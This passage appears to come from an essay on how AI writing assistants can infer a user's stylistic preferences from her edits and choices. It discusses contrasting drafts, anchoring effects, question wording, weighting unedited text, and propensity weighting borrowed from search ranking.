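If an assistant offers the same summary as questions and answers, as paragraphs and as bullet points, the user can change its format with one click instead of dozens of edits. She still makes the earlier trade-off between a better text and less work, but the edit distance is now measured from the draft closest to what she wants.

Even if she makes no edits, her choice also provides a comparison between formats for preference training, because the assistant can pair the draft she chose with the ones she rejected. But the drafts need to differ in little besides the feature being compared. If the version in paragraphs is also much shorter, she may have picked it for its length. And if all three drafts are 200 words long, her choice doesn't show whether she wants 110.

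*FrankenReport* (2026) gives the most direct evidence that such comparisons reveal preferences. People ranked several drafts of a report and explained their rankings. A language model summarised each person's preferences from up to ten reports, with one held back, and then predicted which drafts of the held-back report that person would prefer. It was far more accurate than a baseline that went by the majority. However, the drafts were made by stopping the system at different points rather than by deliberately varying the style, and the paper did not compare this method with learning from edits.

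Reading three 200-word drafts takes about two and a half minutes at an ordinary pace. That may be reasonable for a report, but the surgeons spent an average of only 28 seconds per answer when they had one draft. A developer could limit contrasting drafts to the first few texts of each type, or to cases where the assistant has little evidence about the user's preferred format.

The set of drafts offered can also influence the user's choice. A user with no firm view about length might pick the middle option each time, choosing 140 words from drafts of 80, 140 and 200, but 200 words from drafts of 140, 200 and 300. Varying the set at random would show how much this matters. The order should also be random, in case users favour the first draft.

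Labels such as "best match for you" could increase a draft's influence on the user. Adomavicius and colleagues report that lists of recommended items shifted users' later ratings when the lists displayed predicted ratings, but had no discernible effect when they didn't. A developer can omit such labels, although the draft's wording and format will still affect the user.

### Asking about what the user kept

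After the user finishes editing, the assistant could point out that she kept the question headings and ask whether she wants them next time. A user who left them in to save effort can say no. But if the draft has shifted her judgement or preference, her answer will reflect that shift.

The closest test is *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026), in which students in a university course each wrote a short proposal for a data analysis and then received eight suggestions from GPT-4.1 for improving it. Four suggestions were sound, and the other four each had a deliberate flaw, such as an invented theory with fictitious references or advice to put the main hypothesis after a long background section. The study randomly assigned 64 students to write a reason for accepting or rejecting each suggestion, and 65 to simply accept or reject it.

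Students who had to give reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% for those who didn't. They accepted slightly more of the sound ones, 86% compared with 81%, although that difference could be due to chance. So the requirement made students more selective, rather than just more reluctant to accept suggestions. But many of the reasons for accepting flawed suggestions were empty, such as "it's reasonable", and ten of the 64 students still accepted all eight.

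A question that takes only a click may not work as well. Of the students who made eight separate decisions without giving reasons, 31% accepted everything, compared with 32% in a third group that could accept all the suggestions at once. Wholesale acceptance was noticeably rarer only when students had to explain their decisions. But among students who rejected at least one suggestion, giving reasons raised the median time for all eight decisions from 121 seconds to 297, or about 22 more seconds per suggestion.

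Tao and colleagues asked students to judge suggestions that were objectively flawed, whereas a user's taste for question headings isn't objectively right or wrong. The students also gave reasons before accepting a change, not after leaving one in place, as a user editing a draft would. The experiment suggests that people can evaluate a suggestion more carefully if a product makes them stop and think, but it doesn't test whether their answers would help an assistant learn their taste.

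The wording of a question can also influence the answer. A developer could ask half the users whether to keep the headings next time, and the other half whether to drop them. If 70% of the first group and 50% of the second said yes, the share of users who want headings would appear to be 70% in the first group and 50% in the second, and the 20-point difference would come from the wording. Offering "I don't mind" as an answer should help, because otherwise an indifferent user has to state a preference, which the assistant may then apply to everything she writes.

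### Showing the inferred preference

A product could show the user the description of her preferences that a method such as CIPHER or PROSE has inferred, and let her correct it. Correcting the description is more worthwhile than editing a single draft. She may not bother to remove questions from one summary, but deleting "prefers questions and answers" from the description could keep them out of the next hundred. A description as long as PROSE's takes less than half a minute to read.

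A user can correct the assistant's description of her preferences only where it is clear. An entry such as "consistent format" is too vague for her to correct. Showing where each entry came from would also help. The assistant that Gröner and Chiou tested put all its inferences in a single list, whether they came from changed or unchanged text. The list could instead separate "you removed bullet points from six drafts" from "you left the length alone in six drafts". The user could then see that the second entry might only mean she had been busy.

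However, the description is itself a prediction of the user's taste, and in the recommender experiments, people's answers moved toward such predictions. *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2019) tested several ways of displaying a predicted rating. Graphical displays distorted users' ratings less than numbers did, but no display eliminated the distortion. It arose partly because the prediction and the user's answer were on the same scale.

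If an assistant tells a user that she likes a warm tone, she may agree because the description sounds plausible or flattering. The assistant could instead ask her to describe her taste in her own words before showing her its description. Comparing the two would reveal disagreements, including some that neither her edits nor a request for approval would reveal. As with the few lines she writes before seeing a draft, the assistant should keep her first answer even if she revises it after seeing the assistant's.

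### Giving unedited passages less weight

A learning method can also treat what the user leaves unchanged as weaker evidence than what she edits, which requires no extra work from her. Suppose that users who want question headings keep them in 95% of drafts that have them, and users who don't want them keep them in 60%. If the assistant starts with a 50% probability that a user wants the headings, seeing her keep them in one draft should raise it to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60), or 61%, while seeing her remove them should lower it to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.40), or 11%.

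An unedited passage carries some information about a user's preferences, but much less than an edit does. If the assistant ignored unedited passages, it might stop using bullet points for someone who had happily kept them in every draft. Counting each unedited draft as new approval is also risky. If a user left the headings in five drafts, and each were a separate decision, the probability that the user wants headings would rise to 91%. But a user who never changes formats provides almost no new evidence after the first draft.

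DPO already gives retained features little weight, and it had mixed results when Misra and colleagues used it to train on the weak user's edits. They didn't test intermediate weights. The right weight depends on percentages like the 95 and 60 above, which a developer would have to estimate separately for each feature, such as headings, length and tone.

Discounting unedited passages addresses early stopping, but it can miss the draft's influence on words the user types herself. *Reactive Writers* compared the topics in an AI's suggestions with those in people's finished texts. In a linear model, a topic's frequency in the suggestions predicted its frequency in the texts with a coefficient of 0.64. For example, addiction and distraction made up 18.6% of the suggestions from an assistant critical of social media, and 14.5% of the participants' final texts featured the topic. Some of this overlap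 would exist anyway, because both the suggestions and people's own ideas tend to include obvious topics. But the association also held in passages participants wrote themselves.

### Correcting stored edits

Developers who already have years of logged edits might prefer to remove the draft's influence afterwards. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014) tried this for ratings, using an algorithm that adjusts those known to be biased. It found the approach "very problematic", most likely because anchoring differs so much between users and items, and concludes that developers should avoid the bias when they collect the ratings. Correcting logged edits would have the same problem, because the two groups of users have different anchoring indexes.

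Sinha, Gleich and Ramani are more optimistic in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*. Under stated assumptions, their method uses a single snapshot of a recommender's ratings to estimate which ratings reflect a user's own taste and which the recommender influenced. But the snapshot contains many people's ratings of many items, while a personal assistant has one person's edits, and nearly all of that person's texts began as the assistant's drafts.

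Search engines have a related problem, because people click mostly on results near the top of the page. A lower result may get few clicks because it is irrelevant or because hardly anyone looked at it. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, correct for this with *propensity weighting*. They estimate each position's propensity, which is the probability that a user looks at it, and divide each click by the propensity of its position. If people look at the tenth result 10% of the time, a click there counts as ten clicks. On average, this makes up for the relevant results that people never looked at.

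In simulations, a method that ignored position barely improved with more clicks, because the extra clicks had the same bias. The weighted method approached the performance of one trained on complete relevance ratings. It did worse with few clicks, since a few heavily weighted ones could dominate. Underestimating small propensities could do a lot of harm, while overestimating them did little.

To estimate the propensities, Joachims and colleagues spent a week swapping the top result of a scientific search engine with one at a random position among the first 21. An article is equally relevant wherever it appears, so any drop in its clicks lower down must be due to its position. They needed the swaps only for this estimate, and the clicks used for training came from ordinary rankings.

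For edits, the propensity would be the chance that a user who dislikes a feature changes it. Suppose 20 of 100 users remove the question headings from a draft, and users who dislike these headings remove them 40% of the time. Then about 20 / 0.4 = 50 of the 100 dislike them. If the developer wrongly puts the propensity at 25%, the estimate rises to 80, and at 15% it rises to 133, which is more than the total number of users.

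The calculation requires much more information than a log of edits contains. Propensities differ between a wrong word and a wrong format, and probably between a short email and a long report. They also depend on the user's patience and how busy she is, which the log doesn't record. If she never changes formats, her propensity to correct one is zero, and no weight can recover her preference from edits she doesn't make. People also change drafts for reasons other than taste, as the clinicians did when they added a recent laboratory result. And a draft may change what its reader wants, whereas moving a search result down the page doesn't change its relevance.

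Researchers could imitate the swap experiment by changing how much effort an edit takes. They would give a random half of users a button that turns question headings into paragraphs. If 50% of users with the button remove the headings and 20% of users without it do, users are 0.4 times as likely to make the change by hand as with the button. Both groups should have the same preferences on average, so the difference comes from the button.

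The ratio alone doesn't give the true propensity, because some people who dislike the headings won't press the button either. This doesn't matter for search results, since multiplying every propensity by the same number leaves the ranking unchanged. It could matter for edits, because the missing share might be larger for tone than for format. The button may also suggest to users that they ought to remove the headings. No published work appears to have applied propensity weighting to edited drafts, but such a button would be useful even without the statistics, because users who dislike the headings could remove them.
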